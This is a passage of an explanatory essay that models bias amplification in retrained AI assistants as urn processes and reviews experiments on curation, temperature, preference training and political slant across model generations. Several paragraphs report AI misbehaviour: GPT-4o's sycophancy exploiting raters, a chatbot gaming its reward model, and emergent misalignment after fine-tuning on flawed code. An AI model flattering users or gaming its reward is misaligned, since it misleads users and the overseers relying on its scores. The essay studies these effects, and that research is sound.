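Both companies say that they train on ratings, either directly or through a model that predicts them. Neither says that it trains on the total length of conversations or on return visits. Those figures can still influence the assistant, because the companies use them to help decide what to keep. Meta, for example, switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm partly because users engaged more with the result. The claim that ChatGPT's training directly rewards long conversations is an inference, but it could be correct, since OpenAI gives only examples of its reward signals.

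The GPT-4o episode was also a single update. It suggests that users' reactions can shift an assistant noticeably in one round, but we can't tell from it whether such shifts add up over many rounds. The theory of curation is the best guide to that question.

### Curation as unequal reinforcement

With curation, an answer enters the log only if the user picks it. The style users prefer therefore adds more answers on average, so the loop becomes an urn with unequal additions.

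The rule from the opening example, in which the user picks one of two answers, can also be written as a multiplication. If *p* is A's present share and users pick A over B with probability *q*, then

new share of A = *p* × [1 + (1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1)].

The factor in square brackets is A's selection advantage. The corresponding factor for B is 1 − *p*(2*q* − 1).

Suppose the two styles start with equal shares and users pick A over B 55% of the time. A's selection advantage is then 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05, so its share rises from 50% to 52.5%. It reaches 55.0% in the next round and passes 90% after 22 rounds. By then A's advantage has fallen to about 1.01, because A answers mostly compete with each other. But B's factor is 0.91, so B loses about 9% of its remaining share every round and approaches zero.

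Each round multiplies the odds of A by about 1.1, nearly the same factor as for the police department that replaced its records every round. As in that case, A takes over quickly only when new logs replace the old ones or greatly outnumber them. If the company instead accumulates its data in large batches of equal size, the pool must grow about 3.5 billion-fold before A reaches 90%.

Companies have a reason to prefer recent conversations as training data. Nie and colleagues found that a version of the chatbot trained on conversations with the latest model had 10.6% more engagement depth than a version trained on conversations with earlier models.

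Reference data stops the takeover. If 20% of each training set consists of balanced human answers, A's share settles where

*p* = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × [*p* + 0.1*p*(1 − *p*)],

which is at 59.6%. It gets within a point of that in ten rounds. With 10% reference data the share settles at 69%, and with 1% at 95%.

### What curation maximises

Ferbach and colleagues prove results of this kind for any set of possible outputs and any number of candidates. In their model, the user sees *K* candidates and picks one, with each candidate's chance proportional to its weight *e*^*r*, where the reward *r* measures how much users like that output. Weights of 11 for A and 9 for B give the 55% preference for A in the example.

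The more candidates users see, the faster the preferred style spreads:

| Answers shown per question | A's share after one round | Rounds until A passes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.5% | 22 |
| 4 | 53.8% | 15 |
| Very many | 55.0% | 11 |

Their central result concerns the average weight of the outputs. In each round without reference data, it rises by at least

(*K* − 1)/*K* × (variance of the weights)/(largest weight).

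In the example, the average weight starts at 10 and the variance at 1. The formula gives a gain of at least 1/2 × 1/11, or about 0.045, and the actual gain is 0.05. The average keeps rising as long as users like some outputs better than others. It therefore approaches the maximum, here 11, and the variance shrinks to zero.

Some variety can survive this retraining. Ferbach and colleagues show that the model converges to its original distribution restricted to the outputs that users like best. If A answers come in two versions that users like equally, both survive in their original proportions. This result assumes unlimited data and a perfect learner. If each finite batch of training data replaced the last, the proportions would drift, as they would without curation.

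Curated retraining is also closely linked to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train assistants on people's choices. In that method, the developer rewards the model for answers that people like and penalises it for moving away from the original model. Ferbach and colleagues show that with very many candidates, *t* rounds of curated retraining produce the same model as this method with a penalty of strength 1/*t*, so each further round is like weakening the penalty.

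As in the policing urn, the starting share hardly matters in the long run. Even if A starts at 1%, its share passes 90% after about 70 rounds. If users' tastes stay fixed, the loop amplifies their preference rather than the initial bias.

Curation can also create a bias that nobody prefers. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator on pictures selected by how confidently a classifier recognised them, regardless of subject. The mix of subjects became increasingly uneven, presumably because the classifier recognises some subjects more confidently than others. When two-thirds of the images in each training set were real, the mix stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose.

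Meta ran into a similar problem with emojis. During 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per answer rose from 0.2 to 0.48, although the researchers had removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored. Nie and colleagues blame the training prompts. These were logged conversations, and the model imitates the style of the earlier turns. Here old outputs seem to influence new ones without any direct reward, much as in an urn. (The reward model may still have favoured wording that tends to come with emojis.)

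The loop maximises the score used to select answers, which may differ from what users like. On users' conversations, Nie and colleagues' reward model scored version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. Among real users, however, engagement breadth barely moved and depth fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that it had trained the model to give answers that the reward model could not score reliably, and it kept the rate below 65% in later versions.

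### When tastes follow the assistant

So far the users' tastes have been fixed. Wei and colleagues let them move towards whatever the model shows. Their model describes each output by a list of features and the users' tastes by a list of weights on those features. The reward of an output is the match between the two lists. Each round then has two steps:

new share of an output = *a* × (its share in the reference data) + (1 − *a*) × (its old share) × (its selection advantage)

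new tastes = (1 − *β*) × (old tastes) + *β* × (average features of the new model's outputs).

Here *a* is the share of reference data in each training set, and *β* is how quickly tastes adapt.

With only two styles, a single number *g* can describe the tastes. It is 1 if users have fully adapted to A, −1 if they have fully adapted to B, and 0 if they are indifferent. The second step becomes

new *g* = (1 − *β*)*g* + *β*(2*p* − 1),

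where *p* is A's new share. If users pick A over B with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*g*)), that probability is 50% for *g* = 0, about 55% for *g* = 0.2 and 73% for *g* = 1.

In the next case, the assistant starts at 60% A, users start with no preference, and each round their tastes move a tenth of the way toward what they see. The assistant's mix doesn't change in the first round, because indifferent users favor neither A nor B. But they have seen more of A, so they begin to like it slightly better. They then pick it slightly more often, the next version writes more of it, and the cycle repeats. The table shows the results.

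| A's share at the start | Balanced reference data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | A passes 90% after 19 rounds and approaches 100% |
| 40% | None | B passes 90% after 19 rounds and approaches 100% |
| 60% | 10% | A settles at 87% |
| 40% | 10% | B settles at 87% |
| 60% or 40% | 30% | Both return to 50% |

This is amplification in the strict sense, and it can start without a preference. The loop resembles an urn in which a colour's chance of being drawn rises faster than its share, rather than the standard Pólya urn.

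Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, any single output can be an equilibrium of such a loop. If the model produces only that output and users' tastes match it exactly, neither changes again. They also prove that a mixture of outputs can persist only if users like every output in it equally. In the two-style example, an even split with indifferent users meets this condition, but the slightest lead for either style ends the split.

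Under their condition for winner lock-in, an output is certain to take over if it already has nearly all of the share and users' tastes are close to its features. How close they must be depends on how much the output differs from its nearest rival, since users can more easily tell distinctive outputs apart. With the example's numbers, the theorem applies only if A starts above 95%. Takeovers also happen far outside this range, as the table shows. Aeroplanes started at 10% in the image experiment where they took over.

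With enough reference data there is only one equilibrium, and the loop reaches it from any start. The proof requires at least 83% reference data even if users choose almost at random, and more than 99.7% with the choice rule of the example, although 20% is actually enough in that example. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case, and their experiments support this. When 90% of the training images were real and evenly mixed, all ten subjects stayed close to 10%, whether the simulated users preferred aeroplanes or cats. With 50% real images, aeroplanes levelled off at around half of the output.

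The choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. In another run, Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output. A mix of real images consisting almost entirely of these four subjects achieved this with only a third of the training data, while an even mix fell short with half. The first mix cost slightly more because the rarer images were expensive to collect.

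The experiments are less informative about changing tastes, because they set *β* to 0.01. With that setting, users' tastes could move at most 18% of the way toward what the model showed over 20 rounds, so in practice the experiments test strong and nearly fixed preferences. The same is true of a run with GPT-2, a small language model, in which simulated users who preferred sports news pushed the share of sports news above 90% in ten rounds. When tastes adapted much faster, the preferred content took over more slowly at first, because users began to like the even mix they were seeing.

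Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant shifted their views on the topic. This is evidence that real users adapt in the direction the rule assumes, but not that they follow the rule itself. Under the rule, users have no lasting tastes of their own, and after enough rounds their preferences depend only on exposure. If people keep some of their original preferences, one style's early lead matters less.

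### Assistants that learn from each other's users

Text from one company's assistant often ends up in the training data of another's. Suppose the first company's users pick A 55% of the time and the second company's users pick B 55% of the time. If each assistant were retrained only on its own log, the first would eventually write only A and the second only B. If each company takes 10% of its training data from the other's log, the first assistant settles at about 60% A and the second at about 40%. The exchange has the same effect as 20% balanced reference data, because the tenth from the other log and a tenth of the company's own log together contain equal amounts of A and B.

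The result is less benign if the exchange runs one way. Suppose the second company is small and copies from the first, which takes nothing in return and ends up with only A answers. If the small company gets 5% of its data from the large one, B settles at 47% of the small company's answers. If it gets more than about 9%, B disappears there too, although its own users prefer B. B's selection advantage is never more than 1.1, too little to make up for the constant inflow of A.

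Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study such exchanges in general. They prove that two models trained on each other's outputs settle at a single stable point if both use enough real data. They also show that more curation can leave a model less aligned with its own users, which cannot happen in the single-model theory.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with two image generators, one curated for warm colours and the other for cool ones. Half of the training images were real. The researchers added 2,000 curated images to the 8,000 that the warm model trained on in each round. When at most 30% of the model's generated data came from the cool model, the extra images made its pictures warmer, as intended. In a setting where more came from the cool model, they lowered the warm model's score because they brought in too much of the preference for cool colours.

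Conflicting preferences cause this result, and the researchers chose colours that conflict as much as possible. In a second experiment, they trained two small language models, one that summarises articles and one that paraphrases short texts, each only on material from the other. Neither model changed much at its own task.

### When a preferred answer is still a bias

A company could reply that all of this is the purpose of the training, since it asks users what they like so that the assistant can give them more of it. That is a good answer for much of what curation does. If users prefer correct answers to wrong ones, correct answers spread, and few people would call that bias. Between versions 2 and 8 of Meta's chatbot, the share of replies that broke the instructions for a character fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Nie and colleagues credit the annotators, who labelled and rewrote such replies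 while they judged engagement.

The reply works less well when users disagree. Suppose that 70% of users pick A nine times out of ten, and the other 30% pick B nine times out of ten. A then wins 66% of all comparisons. Starting from an even split, A's share passes 90% after seven rounds and continues towards 100%. The average user is better off than at the start, as the theory predicts, but the 30% who prefer B no longer get the style they want.

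Users who prefer B also get few chances to show it. Once A makes up 92% of the answers, both candidates are in style A about 85% of the time. Few choices of B will appear in the log, partly because the assistant seldom offers it. An assistant that learned each group's preference separately would avoid this. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation of the April update, acknowledges that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference", and promises more ways to personalise ChatGPT.

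Users may also prefer an answer that they would not endorse later. In the same statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them "to look preferable, rather than actually improving the responses". If that is what happened, the training gave users what they picked, but their picks were a poor measure of what was good for them. More ratings of the same kind would not have helped, because they would have had the same flaw.

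The reply fails most clearly when the assistant has created the users' preference. In the 60/40 example, users start out indifferent and end up picking A 73% of the time. A company that looked at its log would conclude that it had served them well. But if the assistant had started with 60% B, the same users would have ended up picking B 73% of the time, and the company would have reached the same conclusion. Their final preference therefore can't justify the outcome. To find out how much of that preference came from the assistant, the company would have to give a random group of users balanced answers for a while and see whether their preference for A fades.

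## Where learned models depart from the urn's assumptions

In most of the loops discussed so far, any steady push towards one style came from users, a ranking rule or outside data. A neural network can also add a push, because it doesn't copy its training data the way an urn duplicates each ball drawn.

### Models rarely draw in exact proportion

An assistant writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At a temperature of 1, it picks each word with exactly the probability it gave that word. At lower temperatures, it picks the most likely words more often than that, which makes its answers more predictable.

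At temperature *T*, the assistant raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a temperature of 0.8, the power is 1.25. Suppose the model has learned its training data perfectly, the choice of style hangs on a single word, and each round's answers replace the old ones. A's share then goes from 60% to

0.6^1.25 / (0.6^1.25 + 0.4^1.25) = 0.528 / (0.528 + 0.318) = 62.4%.

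The next version learns the 62.4% share and overshoots it too. A's share reaches about 78% after five rounds and 98% after ten, even though users have no preference.

This push favours whichever style is ahead, so B would have taken over if it had started with 60%. This is true amplification, as the original argument predicted, but it happens because premise 1 is false. At a 60/40 split, the push is about as strong as the push from users who pick A 55% of the time, and it gets stronger as the lead grows. Users who picked B 55% of the time would barely keep A from rising above 60%.

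A low temperature can also shrink the majority style's share, because it amplifies the most common wording, which may belong to the minority style. Suppose A answers start with one of three openings, each with a probability of 20%, while all B answers start with the same opening, with a probability of 40%. At a temperature of 0.8, A's share falls from 60% to 56% in the first round, and B is ahead after the third.

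Taori and Hashimoto work out how far such errors can carry a loop. Their condition, consistent calibration, is faithful sampling with a tolerance *δ*. Whatever labels the training data carries, the bias statistic of the model's outputs must on average lie within *δ* of its value in that data. In their loop, data accumulates, and each round adds *m* new human examples and *k* examples from the model. If *δ* doesn't grow with the dataset, the model's bias never differs from that of the original human data by more than

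(*m* + *k*)/*m* × *δ*.

The bound comes from finding where the training data's bias stops changing. Suppose that bias has settled at *e* above the original. The model adds up to *δ*, so its outputs have a bias of up to *e* + *δ*, while new human examples add none. If the model adds the full *δ*, the data's bias stays at *e* only when *e* = *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (*e* + *δ*). Solving for *e* gives a bias of *kδ*/*m* in the training data and *kδ*/*m* + *δ* in the model's outputs.

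At a temperature of 0.8, the overshoot peaks at 5 points, when A's share is 80%. If people supply a fifth of the new answers, in the original 60/40 split, A can rise by at most 25 points, to 85%, and the loop settles there. If people supply half, the bound is 70% and the loop settles at 66%. There is no bound without human answers.

Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop on three tasks. In the first, a classifier labelled pictures, half of which showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share it labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 points when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. These rises are surprisingly small for a classifier that always picks the likeliest label. However, earlier research had found that networks that fit their training data exactly can behave like samplers, splitting their answers in roughly the training proportions where they can't tell two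 labels apart.

In the second task, a model labelled the people in photographs of activities such as cooking. In the third, the small language model GPT-2 completed sentences using either nucleus sampling or beam search. Nucleus sampling picks each word at random from the most likely words, which together account for 90% of the probability. Beam search looks for the most likely continuation as a whole. The table shows the runs in which the model produced 80% of the new data.

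| Bias statistic | Human data | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People labelled female, in activities that lean female | 70% | 90% | 97% after 16 rounds |
| Toxic completions, nucleus sampling | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% after 13 rounds |
| Toxic completions, beam search | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% after 13 rounds |
| Quotation marks per completion, nucleus sampling | – | 0.4 | 0.6 after 13 rounds |
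| Quotation marks per completion, beam search | – | 2.5 | 5.7 after 13 rounds |

In activities that leaned male, the share of people labelled female fell below 10%, so both stereotypes grew. But most of the growth in the first row came before the feedback loop began. A single round of training added 20 points, and the 16 rounds of feedback that followed added seven.

Beam search, which breaks the urn's rule most clearly, moved both text statistics further than nucleus sampling did, though one of these changes was welcome because the text became less toxic. Taori and Hashimoto nearly stopped the growth in quotation marks by training the model five times as long, so that it fitted its training text more closely. The last model then produced 0.8 quotation marks per completion instead of 5.7. But it also became far worse at predicting new text, so this is not a practical fix for a real assistant.

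In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring an urn function. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built eleven training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Then they trained three language models on each set and compared the group's share of the data with its share of the models' answers.

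Liu and colleagues found that on questions the training data had covered in other words, the larger group's share of the answers exceeded its share of the data. This held for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and for every sequence that added other training methods. It also held when they used the full probabilities instead of each model's top answer, so the decoding method can't be the whole cause. On questions outside the training data, the effect was weaker and levelled off when one group's share passed 70%. When the models reasoned before answering, the shares in the answers stayed close to those in the data. Liu and colleagues didn't retrain the models on their own answers, but retraining on answers given without reasoning to the covered questions should make the larger group's lead grow.

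### One answer changes many others

Adding a red ball to an urn changes only the share of red. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it on one answer also changes its answers to other prompts.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the effect of one small training step as a product. For a training prompt *u* and any other prompt *o*,

change in the log-probabilities at *o* ≈ −*η* × *A* × *K* × *G*.

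Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and *G* is the gap between the model's prediction at *u* and the training answer. *K* measures how similarly the network treats the two prompts, and *A* depends on the network's current prediction at *o*. In the urn, *K* would be zero for every prompt except the one being trained on. When Ren and Sutherland trained a network on handwritten digits, learning from a 4 also made the network more likely to read similar digits as a 4. Training on either a 4 or a 9 also raised the probability of the other.

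This spill-over can extend well beyond the training task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, such as advising a user to hire a hitman, while the original model never did. The same code had no similar effect when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for flawed code, such as for teaching. So the same answer can reinforce different things depending on the request before it, which a ball's colour can't represent.

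Fine-tuning on milder material can also change a model's answers on unrelated topics. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on economics alone changed the views it expressed on subjects as distant as criminal justice and holiday planning, while its answers to neutral questions about jigsaw puzzles barely changed. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) found that training a model to support certain teams changed its political answers, though sometimes the answers just became confused. These wider effects can also be beneficial. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) found that training on one survey topic brought a model closer to human answers on nearly all the others.

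In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised or lowered 24 traits one at a time, by fine-tuning or prompting, and measured the rest. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the one being changed, and the direction was often hard to guess. For example, fine-tuning models to be more cooperative made them more punitive and more willing to help with harmful requests. With supervised fine-tuning, the effect of changing one trait on a second was a poor predictor of the effect of changing the second on the first.

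In urn terms, the reinforcement matrix has off-diagonal entries, and their sign determines whether the gap between two answers tends to shrink or grow. Suppose each A answer also adds a quarter of a ball to B, and each B answer also adds a quarter of a ball to A. A 60/40 split then drifts back towards 50/50, with the gap halving each time the pool grows about sixfold. If each answer instead removes a quarter of a ball from the other, the same split reaches 100% A, on average, once the pool has grown elevenfold.

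Spill-over can also carry a bias from one topic to another. Suppose 90% of logged answers are about programming and 10% about health, and each answer counts a quarter as much in the other topic as in its own. Programming answers then supply 69% of the training weight for health. If A's share starts at 60% in programming and 20% in health, its expected share in both topics ends up at about 58%. A's share of health answers nearly triples, although nobody asking about health preferred A.

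Training methods that lower the probability of some answers produce another kind of interaction between answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. Ren and Sutherland show that pushing down a rejected answer moves most of its lost probability to the answer that was already most likely. In a simple model with three answers at 60%, 30% and 10%, one large step that pushes down the third answer raises the first to 71% but lowers the second to 26%, even though the second was not rejected. In an urn, removing balls of the third colour would raise the shares of both other colours.

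Preference training sometimes shifts probability to responses that mean the opposite of the preferred one. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". In the same paper, using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

### The counts are not the whole memory

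The urn's state consists only of its ball counts, so each new ball affects the proportions less than the one before. Fine-tuning doesn't automatically reduce the influence of new data in this way. A company may lower the learning rate during a training run, but it can start the next run with a high rate again, regardless of how much data the model has already been trained on.

Suppose each answer moves a model's share of A a thousandth of the way towards that answer's style. In an urn of about 1,000 balls, the first step is the same size, but later steps shrink as balls are added. With faithful sampling, the expected share of A stays constant in both. On average, the urn keeps 99.9% of its initial disagreement (the chance that two answers differ in style) forever, while the constant-step model has 37% left after a million answers, and its share of A eventually approaches 0 or 100%. Keeping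 all the old data doesn't prevent this if training runs only on the new answers.

Constant steps also speed up any systematic push. The next table returns to the assistant with a temperature of 0.8 and a 60/40 start.

| How the assistant learns | Answers until A reaches 78% | Answers until A reaches 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulate, starting with 1,000 answers | about 100,000 | about 29 million |
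| Constant steps of a thousandth | about 4,600 | about 10,300 |
| Replace, with 1,000 answers a round | 5,000 | 10,000 |

A network trained with a constant step size behaves much like one whose developer keeps replacing the data. In continual training, this can happen even if the developer never deletes any data.

The order of the answers matters too. If the constant-step model starts at 50% A and learns from 500 A answers followed by 500 B answers, it ends at 42% A. If the B answers come first, it ends at 58%. An urn would end at 50% either way. Developers usually shuffle the data within a training run, so the order matters most between runs.

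Forgetting can reduce bias because balanced new data soon outweighs biased old data, but this depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues made eleven versions of one model, with political leanings from almost fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set brought every version close to even. DPO on a balanced set left the versions near their original leanings, and undoing a strong leaning took a clear majority of opposing answers. In some sequences with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers, no mixture restored balance.

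The starting weights carry preferences that the log doesn't contain. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning helps predict how misaligned its answers will be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traced this misalignment to a pattern present in the model before fine-tuning. Blocking that pattern during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

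Iterated learning, a theory from research on human culture, is an alternative to the urn for modeling how such preferences act over many rounds. Each learner in the chain learns from what the previous one produced. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved the theory's central result in 2007. If every learner starts with the same prior expectations, updates them on the data by Bayes' rule, and passes on samples of what it then believes, the influence of the original data fades and the chain ends up reflecting the prior. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to language models and argues that subtle biases in the learner grow over the generations.

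In the example, the starting weights might act like 40 extra answers in every training set, 10 of them in style A. If each round's 1,000 answers replace the previous round's, the gap between A's expected share and 25% shrinks by 40/1,040, or about 4%, per round. A's expected share falls from 60% to about 42% in 18 rounds. With 100 answers a round, it falls to about 43% in two. A learner can therefore reverse the bias in its data. If the data accumulates instead, the 40 extra answers have less and less effect as the training set grows.

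In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the theory on two language models with 7 billion parameters. In each of ten rounds, they retrained the original model on 50,000 passages written by the previous round's model, which replaced the earlier training text. One chain began with natural text and another with artificially regular text. A measure of how consistently sentence structure reflects meaning fell from 0.41 to 0.31 in the first chain and from 0.52 to 0.33 in the second. The similar final values are consistent with the shared starting weights moving both chains toward a similar level. However, the passages were sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which also favours common patterns, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the two causes.

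### New outputs and changing contents

A standard urn cannot produce a colour it doesn't hold, but language models regularly write new sentences. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiment, only 2% of the five-word sequences in nucleus-sampled text occurred in the training data. New forms can also displace old ones. In Guo and colleagues' retraining experiments, models began to replace rare irregular verbs with regular forms, such as "wringed" for "wrung", within three rounds. A low temperature alone would normally favour the more common "wrung", so the likelier cause is generalisation from the many verbs that end in "-ed".

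Some urns do allow new colours. Franchini describes one in which each draw adds *ρ* extra balls of the drawn colour, and the first draw of any colour also adds *ν* + 1 balls of colours never seen before. If *ν* is larger than *ρ*, the share of draws that bring a new colour settles at (*ν* − *ρ*)/(*ν* + 1). With *ρ* = 1 and *ν* = 3, half of all draws bring a new colour in the long run. If *ν* is no larger than *ρ*, new colours become ever rarer but never stop appearing. In a related model, vocabulary can grow roughly with the square root of a text's length, so a text of a million words would contain about 1,100 different words.

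These urns keep adding new variants, so no single wording has to take over. But bias depends on how new outputs relate to old ones, which these urns don't specify. Suppose 5% of the assistant's answers are new each round, 30% of those new answers are in style A, and the rest of the answers repeat the training data in proportion. Under replacement, A's expected share falls from 60% to about 45% in 14 rounds and approaches 30%. If 60% of the new answers were in style A, its expected share would stay at 60%. New answers act like balls added from outside the urn, except that the model produces them.

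Developers also remove and rewrite answers. Discarding answers at random shrinks the sample without changing the expected share. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, random filtering made no clear difference to sentence structure, but keeping the 70% of passages that a separate model scored highest preserved it. This filter also reduced the loss of irregular verbs from 43% to 15%.

Rewriting logged answers is like changing the colour of balls in the urn, and a small amount of it can stop one style from taking over. If users pick style A over style B 55% of the time and new logs replace old ones, A's share approaches 100%. If the developer also rewrites 5% of the logged A answers in style B each round, A's share settles at 47%. New text from outside keeps arriving too and acts like reference data.

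### Can a better urn function absorb all this?

A defender of the urn could accept all these results and reply that only the standard version has failed. A temperature of 0.8 simply means an urn function of

*x*^1.25 / (*x*^1.25 + (1 − *x*)^1.25).

The urn can be extended to represent spill-over between outputs with a different reinforcement matrix, forgetting with old balls that lose weight, and a prior with balls added from outside. The theory can then show where an output's share will settle and how long that will take, but only once we know the function that relates the current share to the probability of the next draw.

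An urn function can make bias grow or shrink, so the theory alone doesn't predict which will happen. A function can also be fitted afterwards to almost any steady change. Franchini shows how to recover the function from a rising or falling path. If a pool grows from 1,000 answers to 1,100 while its A answers go from 600 to 662, then 62% of the new answers were in style A, and the function is about 62% at a share of 60%. Every steadily rising path yields some function, so no such path could be evidence against the urn model.

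The recovered function covers only the shares that the loop has visited, so a rise from 60% to 65% fits both a function that leads to 100% and one that levels off at 70%. Chance also makes the function harder to recover, because it typically moves the share by 1.5 points in a batch of 1,000 answers, while a temperature of 0.8 moves it by only 2.4 points.

Even before it is fitted to data, an urn function predicts that a loop returning to an earlier share will on average move in the same direction as before, because the push depends only on the present share. Other bias statistics can break this rule. Guo and colleagues' measure of sentence structure rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in three rounds and then fell to 0.31, passing through the same values in both directions. These are averages over five runs, and the second model showed the same pattern, so chance probably doesn't explain it. The bias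 score in Proskurina and colleagues' experiment also rose and then fell back. Neither measure is a share of outputs, but a rule that depends only on the present value would not produce such a path.

A defender of the urn model can add another variable, such as the number of balls, which might explain another finding by Liu and colleagues. They compared models that all leaned Republican at the end of training. One attempt to change the models' answers flipped 10% of answers in those that had been neutral after the first stage of training, but only 2% in those that had leaned Republican from the start. The second group behaves like an urn with the same share of Republican balls but more balls in total. Each added variable lets the urn model fit more results, which makes it harder to refute.

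A fair test would measure the function, for example by training on eleven mixtures as Liu and colleagues did, before running the loop. Taori and Hashimoto came closest to a full test when they estimated *δ* from the first model alone and used it to bound every later round. The bound held for the dog pictures. For the gender labels it soon passed 100%, which rules nothing out, and the result for quotation marks under beam search exceeded it. The function can also change after it is measured, whenever the developer alters the temperature or the training method, or users' tastes shift.

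## Experiments that track bias across generations of language models

Between 2024 and 2026, five research groups fed language models their own text and tracked a bias statistic from round to round. In some experiments a political slant or gender gap grew within a few rounds, but in others the bias barely changed.

### A political slant that grew

In *Bias Amplification*, Ze Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the political slant of GPT-2. They fine-tuned it on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a new version of every article by continuing its title and each block of 64 tokens (words or word pieces). They trained the next generation on these new versions alone. They repeated this for ten rounds and used a classifier to label each article left, centre or right.

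Before fine-tuning, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles were right-leaning and only about 5% left-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. It reached 67.6% after six rounds of the loop and then levelled off. The centrist share stayed at about 35%, so almost all of the growth came from a drop in the left-leaning share.

Chance is unlikely to explain this change. In an urn refilled with 1,518 balls each round, the share would typically drift by about three percentage points in six rounds, but here it moved by 14. The likelier cause is that the model always wrote its most probable continuation, whereas the urn draws balls in proportion to their shares. A very low temperature breaks the urn's rule in the same way. But the researchers ran each version of the loop only once. The text was also largely incoherent by the tenth round, and the classifier was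 trained on human articles, so its labels for such text are doubtful.

Ze Wang and colleagues tried three remedies. Training for five times as long slowed the rise in bias at first but failed in later rounds, and it made the text worse. Mixing in a random tenth of the human articles each round worked much better, as did keeping all earlier training data. Both also prevented the collapse in text quality.

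They then started a loop from a model fine-tuned only on centrist articles. Even with a tenth of the human articles mixed in, the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. They concluded that human text can prevent model collapse without preventing bias amplification. But all the human articles in this loop were centrist, so they would have raised the centrist share even if the model had added no bias.

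Suppose the model copies its training data faithfully after producing its first batch. If a tenth of each later batch comes from people, the gap between the model's share and the human share shrinks by a tenth per round. If all the data accumulates instead, the first generated batch joins an equal number of human articles, and the expected share stays at the average of the human share and that batch's share.

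| Loop | Share measured | First batch | Faithful urn after ten rounds | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human articles in training | Right-leaning | 53.7% | 53.7% | Peaked at 67.6% |
| A tenth human, balanced | Right-leaning | 53.7% | 40.4% | 41.9% |
| Everything kept | Right-leaning | 53.7% | 43.5% | 42.7% |
| A tenth human, all centrist | Centrist | 72.9% | 90.6% | 88.2% |

The urn's prediction is far off only for the loop without human articles. The close agreement in the other rows may be partly luck, since each row reports a single run and the first model clearly did not reproduce the balance of its training data. Still, the human articles alone could have produced the whole rise in the centrist share.

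The study also looks for separate causes inside the network. Across 66 versions of GPT-2, changes in the weights of 3,243 of its 9,216 neurons correlated with changes in slant, and 1,033 correlated with changes in text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the roughly 363 expected by chance, so the overlap gives little sign of a common cause. These correlations can't show which neurons cause either problem. In the 2025 version of the paper, Ze Wang and colleagues also report simulations in which bias grows without any sampling error.

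### When a poorly served group sends fewer queries

In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Yaxuan Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) repeated the news task with larger models and added simulated users. In their loop, people whom the model serves badly use it less, so the next training set contains fewer of their queries. Left-leaning articles, which represent the poorly served group, fall from 40% to 22% of the 5,000 training examples over three rounds.

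The researchers set this decline in advance instead of making it depend on how well the model served each group. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a group withdraws, but not whether poor service would make it withdraw.

To measure preference bias, they had each model continue 1,000 new articles, half from each side, and counted the right-leaning continuations. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters.

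| Training text | Weights | Right-leaning at the start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Restarted each round | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Model-written | Restarted each round | 55.9% | 64.9% |
| Human | Carried over | 55.9% | 59.8% |
| Model-written | Carried over | 55.9% | 71.4% |

The shrinking share of left-leaning articles raised the bias by four or five points even when people wrote all the training text. Training on the model's own text added about four more points when each generation restarted training, and 12 when each generation kept the previous one's weights.

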